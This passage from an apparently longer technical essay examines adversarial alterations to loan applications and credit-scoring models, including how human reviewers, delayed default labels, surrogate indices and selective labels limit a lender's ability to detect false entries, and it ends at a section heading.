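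A loan officer could act as an independent judge only if the altered field influenced the model but not the officer. Suppose an applicant adds two pets to the application, the model's estimate of the chance of default drops from 12% to 4%, and the officer still thinks the applicant is a poor risk. Unlike a person who sees a cat in an image that a classifier labels a computer, the officer can't be sure the model is wrong, because people with pets might repay more often for reasons nobody has thought of. The outcomes of old loans could show whether they do. The officer's opinion is also a forecast, so whether it should overrule the model depends on how well people forecast.

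### How well people predict default and reoffending

Much of the evidence comes from criminal justice, where the outcome is also uncertain and known only later. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, including their age, sex and criminal history. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The average participant was right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that US courts use, was right about 65% of the time on the same defendants.

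This was a good result for untrained people against a commercial product. But the researchers used old cases, so they could tell participants after every answer whether they had been right. A loan officer waits two years for the same feedback. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. On three other data sets, however, algorithms did better than people, especially when people received no immediate feedback.

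Suppose a loan reviewer correctly labels 65% of the borrowers who will default and 65% of those who will repay. Among 100 applicants with a 12% default rate, the reviewer would correctly label about 8 of the 12 future defaulters, but would also label as defaulters about 31 of the 88 people who would repay. About four out of five of the reviewer's "default" labels would be wrong. An experimenter who used these labels to decide whether an attack had fooled the model would mostly be measuring the reviewer's mistakes.

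Green and Chen (2019) studied loans in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They asked people recruited online to make predictions about either defendants awaiting trial or borrowers, with the help of a statistical risk assessment presented in several ways. The assessment improved people's predictions, but in every condition participants were unable to judge how accurate their own predictions or the algorithm's were, and they didn't rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. People checking labels need to be able to judge accuracy, because they have to recognise when the model is wrong.

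Neither the two studies of defendants nor Green and Chen's study used professionals, so experienced loan officers might do better. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams compared professional underwriters with an algorithm in *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending. Loans that the algorithm underwrote earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The researchers attribute the difference partly to people's limited ability to analyse complex applications and partly to conflicts of interest between underwriters and the lender. The professionals did only slightly worse, and some of the gap may have come from incentives rather than poor judgement. But someone who is slightly worse than the model on average is poorly placed to tell when the model is wrong.

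None of these experiments tested people on deliberately altered rows. A reviewer might do better than the model on those, particularly if the attacker had exploited a peculiarity of the model. Researchers could test this by altering old applications and showing them to loan officers. There is little reason to expect officers to do better on simple lies about income, because the false figure misleads them too.

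### Which fields an expert looks at

Researchers studying altered tables have mostly asked whether a reviewer would notice that something is wrong, not whether the reviewer could supply the label. Ballet and colleagues point out that fields, unlike pixels, are not interchangeable. They also argue that most people can say what a picture shows and whether it looks altered, whereas a table is harder to read and requires expertise. They expect an expert to check only a few important fields closely, so their attacker increases the applicant's number of pets instead of their income.

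They turn this into a measure of how perceptible an alteration is:

*d*<sub>v</sub>(*r*) = ‖*r* ⊙ *v*‖².

In this formula, *r* lists the change to each field and *v* lists how important each field is to the expert. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each change by the importance of its field, and the bars measure the overall size of the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that income has an importance of 0.9 and the number of pets 0.1. Raising the stated income by a tenth of its possible range scores (0.1 × 0.9)² = 0.0081. Raising the number of pets by a fifth of its range scores (0.2 × 0.1)² = 0.0004. The change to the pets is twice as large but, by this measure, about 20 times less perceptible.

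Their attack, LowProFool, starts from the original row and changes it in small steps. Each step moves the model's prediction towards the desired class while keeping the weighted size of the change small, then resets any out-of-range field to the nearest value found in the data. The attack returns the least perceptible row that changed the decision. The researchers tested it on neural networks trained on four credit datasets, using 250 test rows from each, and compared it with DeepFool, an attack designed for images that minimises the unweighted size of the change.

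| Credit data | Decisions flipped by LowProFool | Decisions flipped by DeepFool | Weighted change, LowProFool | Weighted change, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% | 100% | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Credit card default | 86% | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 97% | 100% | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94% | 99.6% | 0.014 | 0.024 |

LowProFool flipped slightly fewer decisions than DeepFool but did better on the weighted measure in every data set, partly because it is designed to minimise that measure. Its unweighted changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's. The flips show that the models depended on fields only weakly related to the outcome, which a lender should want to know.

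No expert took part, so the results don't show that an expert would miss the changes. The researchers used the strength of each field's correlation with the outcome in the data as a simple stand-in for an expert's intuition about its importance. Real reviewers may check fields that are weak predictors of default but easy to verify, such as a postcode, and a reviewer who finds one false entry has a reason to check the rest.

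Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, separated a field's importance to the model from whether staff check it, which is closer to how a company works. In their measure, changing a field that staff check carries a penalty of α + β*v*, where *v* is the field's importance to the model and α and β are adjustable weights. Changing a field that staff don't check carries a penalty of β(1 − *v*). The penalty is therefore lowest for an unchecked field that the model relies on heavily.

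They tested this on the German Credit data, using 82 applications that their model had correctly rejected as risky. They assumed that staff would check 10 of the 20 fields, including the purpose and amount of the loan. Three existing attack programs failed completely at first because they stopped as soon as the estimated risk fell below 50%, while the model rejected anything above 19.2%. Once the researchers corrected this, all three got every application accepted. With the usual measure of distance, one of them altered checked fields 592 times, or about seven per application. The new measure reduced this by 64% to 214, or fewer than three per application. The other two improved by only about 16%.

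In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the estimated risk from 0.275 to 0.127 and got the loan accepted. The researchers call such changes highly imperceptible and think staff would probably not notice them. As with LowProFool, this is a guess, because the researchers assumed which fields staff check and didn't observe staff checking applications.

They also tried the approach on a real fraud-detection system, which they don't identify. They submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions, and 35 of them received a lower risk score than the originals. The system accepted 6 automatically, so no person had a chance to catch them. An altered loan application can avoid review in the same way if the lender sends only borderline applications to a reviewer. If a lender reviewed only those scored between 6% and 10%, it would automatically refuse the true row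 in the running example, at 12%, and automatically approve the altered one, at 4%.

### Telling the reviewer what the model relied on

Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense*, start from the problem that the true label is missing. They consider a customer who applies for credit insurance and may lie about age or salary. They propose to tell the reviewer which facts to check instead of asking for the label. Their method treats every application as suspicious and works as follows:

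1. Find many other rows that the model would decide differently.
2. Move in a straight line from the application towards each of these rows and find the point where the decision changes.
3. Generate new rows around these points and record the model's decision on each.
4. Train a small decision tree to imitate the model on these rows.
5. Read off the fields that matter most in the tree and give the list to the reviewer.

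If income alone could change the decision, the reviewer would need only proof of income. The method suits a lender well because it needs only the application and the ability to query the model, not the original row or the true label. It would also help against the attacker Ballet and colleagues imagine, who exploits fields that the model uses and the expert ignores. For example, if the decision depended on the number of pets, that field should appear on the list.

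Renard and colleagues give one example from the German Credit data, in which changing an applicant's age from 47 to 46 turned a refusal into an approval. Their method gave the amount of credit an importance of 0.43, credit history 0.28 and age 0.10. Age ranked third, but the researchers argue that it was the first field on the list that a customer could easily manipulate. They present the work as preliminary, and one example can't show how often the altered field would rank near the top. The list also doesn't show whether a field is false. An applicant who really earns 52,000 would get the same list as one who falsely claims to, and both would have to send in a payslip.

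### Attempts to measure what reviewers would notice

In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) argue that people notice altered values in a table more easily than altered pixels. They illustrate this with two pictures of a koala that look the same and two medical records that plainly differ. This is compatible with the claim that tables are hard to read, because the two claims concern different tasks. Anyone who has both records can see that a number has changed, but a reviewer who has only the altered record has to decide whether the number is believable, which is hard when it is an ordinary income such as 52,000.

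The researchers propose seven properties of an imperceptible alteration. It should stay close to the original row, change few fields, fit the overall pattern of the data, and avoid large changes to fields that normally vary little. It should also leave fixed traits such as race unchanged, use only realistic values, and keep related fields consistent with each other. Checking most of these properties, as defined, requires comparing the altered row with the original, so a lender without the original could directly check only whether the values are realistic and whether related fields agree.

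The attacks they tested often failed even these checks. In one record from a data set on reoffending, DeepFool changed a man's age from 80 to 18 and his prior offences from 0 to 38, but left him in the age group "Greater than 45". On two medical data sets, all the attacks changed nearly every field. LowProFool did worst there among the three attacks with no fixed limit on the size of the change. In one diabetes record, it raised the body mass index from 29.7 to 67.1 and the glucose reading from 74 to 199. These two fields had the most influence on the model's predictions, and a doctor would surely notice the changes. LowProFool handles only numerical fields, so the researchers didn't test it on their credit data, where it may do better.

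Among the attacks without a fixed limit, the successful ones generally made larger changes than the unsuccessful ones. He et al. conclude that there is a trade-off between fooling the model and going unnoticed. That trade-off is plausible for programs that change many fields at once, but it needn't hold for an applicant who changes one field to a believable value.

In *TabAttackBench*, the 2025 comparison of attacks, He and colleagues combined four of these properties into a single score, where lower means harder to notice. They called an attack imperceptible if it scored below 0.181, the lowest score for random noise. DeepFool was the best balanced of five attacks across eleven data sets, none of which concerned loan default. Three others fooled the models often, but their changes counted as perceptible.

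Their way of combining the four properties is questionable. They use a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the lowest values, and say this makes a deficiency in any one property count. But low values are good here, so one good score can outweigh three bad ones. An alteration that scored a conspicuous 0.9 on three properties and 0.01 on the fourth would have a harmonic mean of about 0.04 and count as imperceptible.

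Neither study measured whether reviewers noticed anything, which is a more basic problem. For images, researchers can show altered digits to 40 people and count their answers. For tables, they have used the formulas instead of that experiment, so claims that a reviewer would miss an altered application remain largely untested. The formulas also don't show whether the applicant would repay, since people with ordinary-looking rows can default and people with odd ones can repay.

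### Catching a false fact

Loan reviewers can catch a false statement in an application, but they can't check whether the applicant will repay. A reviewer who phones the employer can learn that the applicant earns 38,000, because that is already true on decision day. The lender can then run the model on the corrected application and refuse the loan without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid.

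This is often all the lender needs, and for a lie about income it is better than a second opinion on the risk. It doesn't help with the post office box, because the box is real, and it doesn't give experimenters true labels. A perfect reviewer would expose all 100 liars in the earlier example, but 88 of them would have repaid, so an experimenter who counted every exposed lie as a future default would be wrong about those 88.

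The difference also matters under the EU AI Act, which classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Lenders that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

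A reviewer can do much of this without predicting default. They can confirm the income, notice that an application falls outside what the model was built for, and stop a decision based on a false entry. The duty would be much harder to meet if reviewers had to recognise which individual forecasts are wrong. Green and Chen's participants could not do that even when they were shown the algorithm's estimate.

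Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a lender needs to check the amended text before relying on the original date.

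## A label that comes late and is partly chance

A lender that can't confirm an applicant's income can wait to see whether the applicant repays the loan. In the running example the wait is 24 months, and meanwhile the lender keeps approving loans with the same model. The outcome is also weak evidence about any single application, because some honest borrowers default and most applicants who lie repay. Researchers have found ways to learn more from late labels, or to work without them for a while. These methods handle ordinary changes in borrowers better than deliberate lies.

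### What a lender learns before the window closes

A lender can label a loan as a default as soon as the borrower defaults, but usually has to wait until the 24-month window closes to label it as good. A borrower who goes 90 days past due in month five has defaulted, while one who has paid on time for five months could still default in the next 19. Until the window closes, the only settled labels are defaults and loans paid off early.

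A lender that counts every other loan as good will underestimate the risk of its recent loans. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity*, call such labels provisional. They define the maturity of a group of loans as the share of its eventual defaults that have already happened, so that

default rate so far = maturity × final default rate.

Suppose a third of all defaults within 24 months happen in the first eight. A group of applicants who lied about their income and have a final default rate of 12% would have a rate of 4% after eight months. If the model had predicted 4% for the full 24 months, a lender that compared the two figures would think the model was working. Dividing the eight-month rate by the maturity gives the correct final rate, 4% ÷ ⅓ = 12%.

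Yin and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 4.2 million US mortgages, using default within seven years as the label. For the six most recent years of lending, models trained on provisional labels typically predicted default rates about 60% too low. Correcting for maturity cut the error by more than half after 2012, but by only 18–42% during the housing crisis of 2006–2012. In a preregistered replication on small-business loans and federal civil cases, the correction cut the error by 73% and 91%.

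Using only loans with final labels produced larger errors than using provisional labels. The typical error was 78% during the crisis and 116% afterwards, because the loans old enough to have final labels came from a different economy. The correction raises or lowers the predicted default rate for a whole year's loans but barely changes how the model ranks borrowers within that year, so it doesn't help a lender identify applicants who altered their applications.

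The correction also assumes that new loans go bad at the same pace as old ones. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists this as a blind spot of all such extrapolation, along with the risk that the earliest labels are unrepresentative. If liars tend to default sooner than other borrowers, the correction will overstate their final default rate. In one theoretical example from Yin and colleagues, two years into a seven-year window, a group that defaults 30% faster than usual appears 19% riskier than it is. The lender could estimate the group's own pace from its early defaults, but with a similar timing curve, reaching the same precision would take 58 times as much data.

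The lender keeps receiving altered applications while it waits for labels. Suppose it approves 1,000 loans a month and 1% of them rest on a false income like the one in the example. In the 24 months before the first month's labels are final, it approves 240 such loans. About 29 of these will default, compared with the roughly 10 that the model predicted. The share may also rise above 1%, because an applicant finds out within days whether the lie worked and can tell other people long before the lender has its first complete set of outcomes.

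### How fraud detection and data-stream research handle the gap

Banks that look for credit card fraud also get most of their labels late. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes the process at a company that handles card payments. A model scores each day's transactions, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the few most suspicious ones, which produces labels almost immediately. Other labels come later, when cardholders notice a strange payment and dispute it. If nobody has disputed a transaction after a set period, such as a month, the company assumes it was genuine.

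The quick labels are up to date but unrepresentative, because investigators call only about transactions that already look bad. The slow labels cover everything but may describe tricks that fraudsters have since abandoned. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore train one classifier on each kind and average their estimates:

*P*(fraud) = α · *P*<sub>quick</sub>(fraud) + (1 − α) · *P*<sub>slow</sub>(fraud), with α = 0.5.

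If they pooled the labels instead, the quick ones would have little influence, since investigators can check only a tiny fraction of transactions. In an earlier paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) found on two real data sets that keeping the two kinds of label separate could substantially increase the share of alerts that were real frauds.

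A lender can copy only part of this. A phone call can settle the label for a card purchase because the cardholder already knows whether they made it, but a lender's call to an employer settles only whether the stated income is true. A lender could train one model on recently checked applications and another on old loans with known outcomes, but it shouldn't average their results, because the first estimates the chance of a lie and the second estimates the chance of default.

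Delay also affects how quickly a lender can repair a model. Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, studied this at BGL BNP Paribas, a Luxembourg bank that uses a model to screen transactions. Labels there take about 10 days to arrive, and a retrained model takes another four weeks to pass the bank's checks. A model in use can therefore have learned only from cases older than the two delays combined. That is about 38 days for the bank, and 25 months for a lender with a 24-month window and a month of checks. Applicants could use a new kind of lie for more than two years before its final outcomes affected the lender's model.

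Simonetto replayed more than a million of the bank's transactions to compare strategies for deciding when to retrain. Some retrained at fixed intervals, and others used a drift detector, a statistical test that raises an alarm when the data or the model's errors change. Ignoring the delays made the strategies look better than they were. With the delays included, the best score fell from 0.5909 to 0.5871 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which by Simonetto's rule of thumb corresponds to roughly 1,100 transactions. The order of the detectors also changed. For example, HDDM-W supplied 2 of the best trade-offs between accuracy and number of retrainings without delays, and 17 with them. On Lending Club's loans, ignoring delays also made the strategies look too good and changed their order.

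*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the usual labelling delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for credit scoring. A drift detector that relies on the model's errors can't respond to a loan's outcome until its label arrives. Provisional labels are available sooner, but they make recent loans look safer than they are. On their mortgage data, Yin and colleagues found that ADWIN, a popular detector, raised 15 false alarms that the default rate had fallen. Correcting the labels reduced the false alarms to between 2 and 4, but ADWIN then missed more of the real changes.

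Experimenters have all the outcomes on file, so they can easily train a model by accident on labels a lender wouldn't have yet. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark built from public credit data, now scores each application with a model trained only on labels already settled when the application arrived. An earlier release re-scored every unsettled loan each time the model was retrained, so a loan's final score usually came from a model that had learned from almost all the loans before it. The current rule gives a fair test of how well a model ranks applicants after only a few hundred outcomes. But the benchmark keeps its loans in random order, so it doesn't test what happens when applicants change their behaviour.

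### What one outcome reveals about one application

Suppose the 24 months are over and the borrower has defaulted. The lender might now conclude that the application was false. Assume that 1 in 100 approved applications states a false income, that these borrowers default 12% of the time, and that the honest ones default 4% of the time, as the model predicts. Bayes' rule then gives

P(altered | default) = (0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99 × 0.04) = 0.0012 / 0.0408 ≈ 2.9%.

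The default raises the probability that the borrower lied from 1% to 2.9%. In a group of 10,000 approved borrowers, 12 liars and 396 honest people would default, so a lender that accused every defaulter of lying would be wrong about 97% of them.

Repayment tells the lender even less:

P(altered | repaid) = (0.01 × 0.88) / (0.01 × 0.88 + 0.99 × 0.96) = 0.0088 / 0.9592 ≈ 0.9%.

The outcome is weak evidence of a lie because some honest borrowers default and most liars repay. A default multiplies the odds that the borrower lied by 0.12 / 0.04 = 3, and repayment multiplies them by 0.88 / 0.96 ≈ 0.92. Even if liars defaulted 40% of the time, a default would raise the probability of a lie only to about 9%. A higher starting probability makes more difference. If 1 in 10 applications were altered, a default would raise the probability to 25%, which might justify looking at the file again but not accusing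 the borrower.

Waiting longer doesn't help, because the final label is a single draw and can't show whether the probability behind it was 4% or 12%.

### How many loans it takes

Chance matters less in a group. Suppose the lender suspects a particular broker of inflating incomes. The model predicts a 4% default rate for the broker's customers, and the lender wants to know whether the real rate is higher. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the 4% is right, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the problem if there is one. With a normal approximation, the number of loans it needs is

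*n* = [1.645 √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)².

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the predicted default rate and *p*<sub>1</sub> the real one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% and the 80%.

If every application from the broker is altered, *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.12. The square roots are 0.196 and 0.325, so the lender needs (0.322 + 0.273)² / 0.08² ≈ 56 loans. If only one in ten is altered, the real default rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%. The difference from the predicted rate is then a tenth as large, and because the formula divides by the square of that difference, the lender needs about 3,900 loans.

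The lender could also check sooner. The last column below is for a check made when a third of the eventual defaults have happened, assuming that this fraction is the same for altered and honest loans. Both rates in the formula are then a third of their final values.

| Share of applications altered | Final default rate | Loans needed after 24 months | Loans needed when a third of defaults have happened |
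|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 56 | 176 |
| One in ten | 4.8% | about 3,900 | about 12,200 |
| One in a hundred | 4.08% | about 373,000 | about 1.15 million |

Exact binomial calculations require more loans, because the normal curve fits small whole-number counts of defaults badly. With 56 loans, an exact test has only about a 68% chance of catching the broker who alters everything. To reach 80%, the lender needs 65 loans, with an alarm at six or more defaults.

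Outcomes can therefore expose a broker who alters every application, given two years and a few dozen loans, but they are close to useless against scattered lies. A lender approving 1,000 loans a month would need 31 years to collect the 373,000 loans in the bottom row.

Even these figures are optimistic. They are correct only if borrowers default independently and exactly 4% of honest applicants default. But a factory closure can push many borrowers into default at once, and a slightly weaker economy could easily raise the default rate among honest applicants to 4.8%. In the mortgage data that Yin and colleagues used, default rates moved tenfold around the housing crisis. The lender can allow for the economy by comparing the broker with other brokers in the same months, but the comparison group's default rate is also partly chance, so the lender needs more loans. And a lender that tests 200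 honest brokers at the 5% level should expect about ten false alarms.

### Missed payments in the first months

Borrowers usually owe their first payment long before the outcome window ends, and some never make it. Lenders call a loan that goes bad almost immediately an early payment default. The US Federal Housing Administration defines this, for the home loans it insures, as a loan that becomes 60 days delinquent within the first six payments.

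A borrower whose finances were as described should normally manage a few payments, so a default within the first few suggests that the description was wrong. A default in month 20 is more likely to result from something that happened after the borrower applied. An early default could therefore be better evidence of a lie than the final label, if liars do default sooner.

The FHA treats an early payment default as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of anything. Each month, lenders must review every such default to check that they followed the rules when making the loan. After severe storms in Texas, FHA (2025) waived certain reviews for loans in the disaster area that had closed before the storms, because lost jobs, damaged homes or forced moves could likely explain the defaults. The agency had also suspended the reviews during the Covid-19 pandemic.

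The figures that link early default to lying come mostly from companies that sell fraud detection. One of them, BasePoint, studied more than 16,000 loans and found that seven in ten early payment defaults could be linked to a significant misrepresentation on the application, according to Mortgage Daily. It also found that loans with egregious misrepresentations were up to five times more likely to default in the first six months.

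These two numbers are less consistent than they look. If misrepresentation makes early default five times as likely, and 1% of applications contain it, Bayes' rule puts the probability of misrepresentation after an early default at about 5%. For that probability to be 70%, about 32% of all loans would have to contain misrepresentation. Perhaps they did, or perhaps the company's "significant" errors included much milder ones than its "egregious" errors. Either way, a lender whose applicants are mostly honest shouldn't assume that seven in ten of its own early defaulters lied.

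The credit rating agency Fitch reviewed the files of 45 US subprime mortgages in 2007. *Fraud and incompetence led to subprime crisis, Fitch says* reports that the analysts found the appearance of fraud or misrepresentation in almost every file, though poor underwriting was more common than outright deception. Calculated Risk (2007), a finance blog, quotes Fitch's caveat that the sample was very limited and that the analysts had selected it for bad payment patterns and high risk. The study had no comparison group of loans that borrowers were repaying, so it can't show how much more common false statements were among the bad loans. If nearly every subprime file of the period had problems, missed payments did little to distinguish the files with problems from those without.

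Early payment defaults are unusual in car lending. A fraud analyst at Point Predictive told Auto Finance News that they happen in less than 1% of prime loans and less than 5% of subprime ones. In the same article, 91% of surveyed lenders called early payment default an early indicator of fraud that they had missed. Lenders may believe this partly because they investigate early defaulters and not other borrowers.

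Some data sets define fraud by missed payments. *The zero-inflated promotion cure rate regression model applied to fraud propensity* (2015) uses records from a large Brazilian bank and classes customers as fraudsters if they never make a payment. This definition includes an honest borrower who loses their job in the first week and never pays, but excludes a liar who makes one payment. Nobody could use such data to test whether missed first payments reveal fraud, because the answer is yes by definition.

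Arrears of 30 days are a weaker sign than default but more common. Everyone who reaches 90 days past due has first been 30 days past due, so a lender that watches for 30-day arrears will catch every future default under a 90-day rule, along with people who forgot a payment and then caught up. Suppose that 4 in 100 borrowers eventually default and another 8 fall 30 days behind but recover. Then only a third of those who fall behind will default. The real proportion depends on the lender and the kind of loan, and a lender can work it out from its own old loans. This would measure how well arrears predict default. To measure how well they reveal lies, the lender would also need to know which of the old applications were false.

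An applicant who plans to default can also use money from the loan itself to make the first few payments. If they know that the lender watches the first six months, they can pay for six months and then stop.

### Using early payments in place of the outcome

Economists have a formal method for replacing a late outcome with early ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, start from job training programmes, whose effects on employment can take a decade to appear. They assume that the researcher has two data sets. One shows who received the training and what happened to them soon afterwards. The other shows early and late outcomes for other people but not whether they were trained. The method has three steps:

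1. In the second data set, learn to predict the late outcome *Y* from the early outcomes *S* and background facts *X*. The prediction, E[*Y* | *S*, *X*], is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the first data set.
3. Compare the average index of people who received the training with that of people who didn't.

They tested it on a programme in California with nine years of results. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. Six quarters of early outcomes were enough to get close to the long-term effect on employment, and the estimate's standard error was 35% smaller than that of an estimate based on the full nine years.

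For a lender, *S* could be the payment record over the first six months and *Y* default within 24. The "treatment" would be the lie. The method then needs a condition called surrogacy: once *S* and *X* are known, the treatment must provide no further information about *Y*. In other words, a liar and an honest borrower with the same early payments and the same application must be equally likely to default later. It also needs comparability, which means that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in both data sets. (A third condition, that nothing hidden influences both who gets the treatment and the outcomes, holds automatically if the researcher assigns the treatment at random.)

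Surrogacy is unlikely to hold for a false income. The liar still earns 38,000 after six punctual payments, and the loan is still too large for that income. The following invented figures match the default rates in the running example:

| First six months | Share of honest borrowers | Of these, default within 24 months | Share of liars | Of these, default within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 5% | 42% | 15% | 46% |
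| Paid on time | 95% | 2% | 85% | 6% |
| All | 100% | 4% | 100% | 12% |

A lender that learned the index from honest borrowers would predict a default rate of 0.15 × 42% + 0.85 × 2% = 8% for the liars. This is better than the 4% the model predicted from their applications, and it is available 18 months early. But it misses half of the extra risk, because most liars pay on time at first, and those who do later default three times as often as honest borrowers who also paid on time at first.

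*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy fails if an unobserved factor influences both the early and the late outcomes, even when the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early ones. The borrower's true income is such a factor. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early outcome and worsens the late one. This could happen when a borrower uses the loan to make the first payments. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also studies how hidden factors affect the method and proposes an alternative for these cases.

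Athey and colleagues show that surrogacy can't be tested with the two data sets the method uses, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. They hope instead that researchers will build a library of early outcomes that have worked as surrogates in many past studies. This is reasonable for job training, since trainees have no reason to make the early results misleading. A library built from past lies would be less reliable, because applicants can change how they lie once they learn what the lender is watching.

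A more basic obstacle is that the first data set must show who received the treatment, and a lender doesn't know who lied. The method is better suited to an experiment in which the lender demands payslips from a random half of its applicants and compares early arrears in the two halves. The lender then knows who received the treatment, but the index would probably understate the benefit of asking for payslips, because some of the liars they keep out would have paid on time for six months and defaulted later.

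### Estimating accuracy with no outcomes at all

Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on new cases before any outcomes arrive. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called Average Thresholded Confidence. It uses old cases with known labels to set a confidence threshold, so that the share of those cases above the threshold equals the model's accuracy on them. If the model was right about 92% of old cases, the threshold is set so that 92% of them are above it. The estimated accuracy on new cases is the share of them above the same threshold.

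This worked well on image and text collections that differed from the training data in ordinary ways, such as blurred pictures or photographs from new sources. The estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues prove that no such method can work in general. The old data, with rows *x* and labels *y*, has distribution *p*<sub>s</sub>(*x*, *y*), and the new rows, which have no labels, have distribution *p*<sub>t</sub>(*x*). The accuracy of an arbitrary model on the new data can be determined only if these two distributions, together with some assumption about what has changed, allow only one *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y* | *x*), the chance of each label given the row. Knowing those chances would also give the best possible predictions, so estimating the accuracy is as hard as finding the best model.

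Suppose that half of last year's applicants stated an income of 38,000 and half stated 52,000, with default rates of 12% and 4%. This month, 30 out of 100 state 38,000 and 70 state 52,000, and the lender approves those 70. If 20 of them have had a raise that made them as safe as others on 52,000, the expected default rate among the 70 is 4%. If those 20 are lying and still default at 12%, the expected number of defaults is 50 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.12 = 4.4, or about 6.3%. The application data are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only those data and last year's loans must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong in at least one of them.

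Two assumptions are common in this research. Under covariate shift, the mix of rows changes but each kind of row keeps its old default rate, as with the raises. Under label shift, the proportion of defaulters changes, but defaulters and repayers each fill in the form as they did before. Under either assumption, a lender can reweight its old loans to resemble the new applicants and calculate the model's accuracy. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the same data fit both assumptions but the two assumptions give different accuracies, so the lender has to know which kind of change it faces.

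Lying about income breaks both assumptions. People who state an income of 52,000 now default more often than they used to, which contradicts covariate shift. People who go on to default now state higher incomes than they used to, which contradicts label shift. An ordinary change in the economy might break both assumptions by chance, but an applicant lies to make a risky case look like a safe one, and doing so changes the relation between the row and the outcome.

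The confidence method would also overestimate accuracy when applicants overstate their income. The model is 88% confident that someone on 38,000 will repay and 96% confident that someone on 52,000 will. Overstating income therefore raises the model's confidence, and the estimated accuracy stays the same or rises, although the applicant is no more likely to repay.

According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a well-calibrated estimate can stand in for a missing label if, given the row and the prediction, the label's arrival doesn't depend on its value. Loans don't meet this condition during the outcome window, because defaults become known before repayments do. An altered row doesn't meet the calibration requirement, because an estimate of 4% for someone with a 12% risk is too low.

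A lender can still monitor the rows themselves for changes. The framework in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* monitors six fields in Lending Club's data, including stated income, debt relative to income and credit score. In the example above, a lender would easily notice that the share of applicants stating 52,000 had risen from 50% to 70%. If only 1 in 100 applicants lied, the change would probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation. Even a large jump could come from pay raises or lies, so the lender would have to check some incomes to find out which.

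## Refused loans and the outcomes nobody sees

A lender eventually learns whether each of its borrowers repaid, but never whether the people it refused would have. If it refuses applications that look altered, it will find out whether the dishonest applicants it missed repaid, but not how many of the applicants it refused would have done so. Lenders can estimate the missing outcomes, but most methods need assumptions that tend to fail when applications have been altered. The most reliable method is to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants among those the lender suspects.

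### Labels that depend on the decision

Let *A* = 1 if the lender approves an application and *A* = 0 if it refuses. Let *Y\** be the true label, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The lender's records then contain

*Y* = *Y\** if *A* = 1, and nothing if *A* = 0.

Researchers call outcomes selective labels when they are seen only for the cases a decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that exist only if the decision is positive. A refused loan's label is of the second kind, since nobody can default on a loan they didn't get. The applicant may have borrowed elsewhere, and a credit bureau may sell that record,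 but it describes a different loan on different terms.

Many lenders build and test their models only on approved loans. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, call this the "known good-bad" approach and warn that it can be highly misleading. The approach measures the model's error rate on approved applicants (*A* = 1), but the lender wants to know the error rate on all applicants.

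### False alarms that leave no trace

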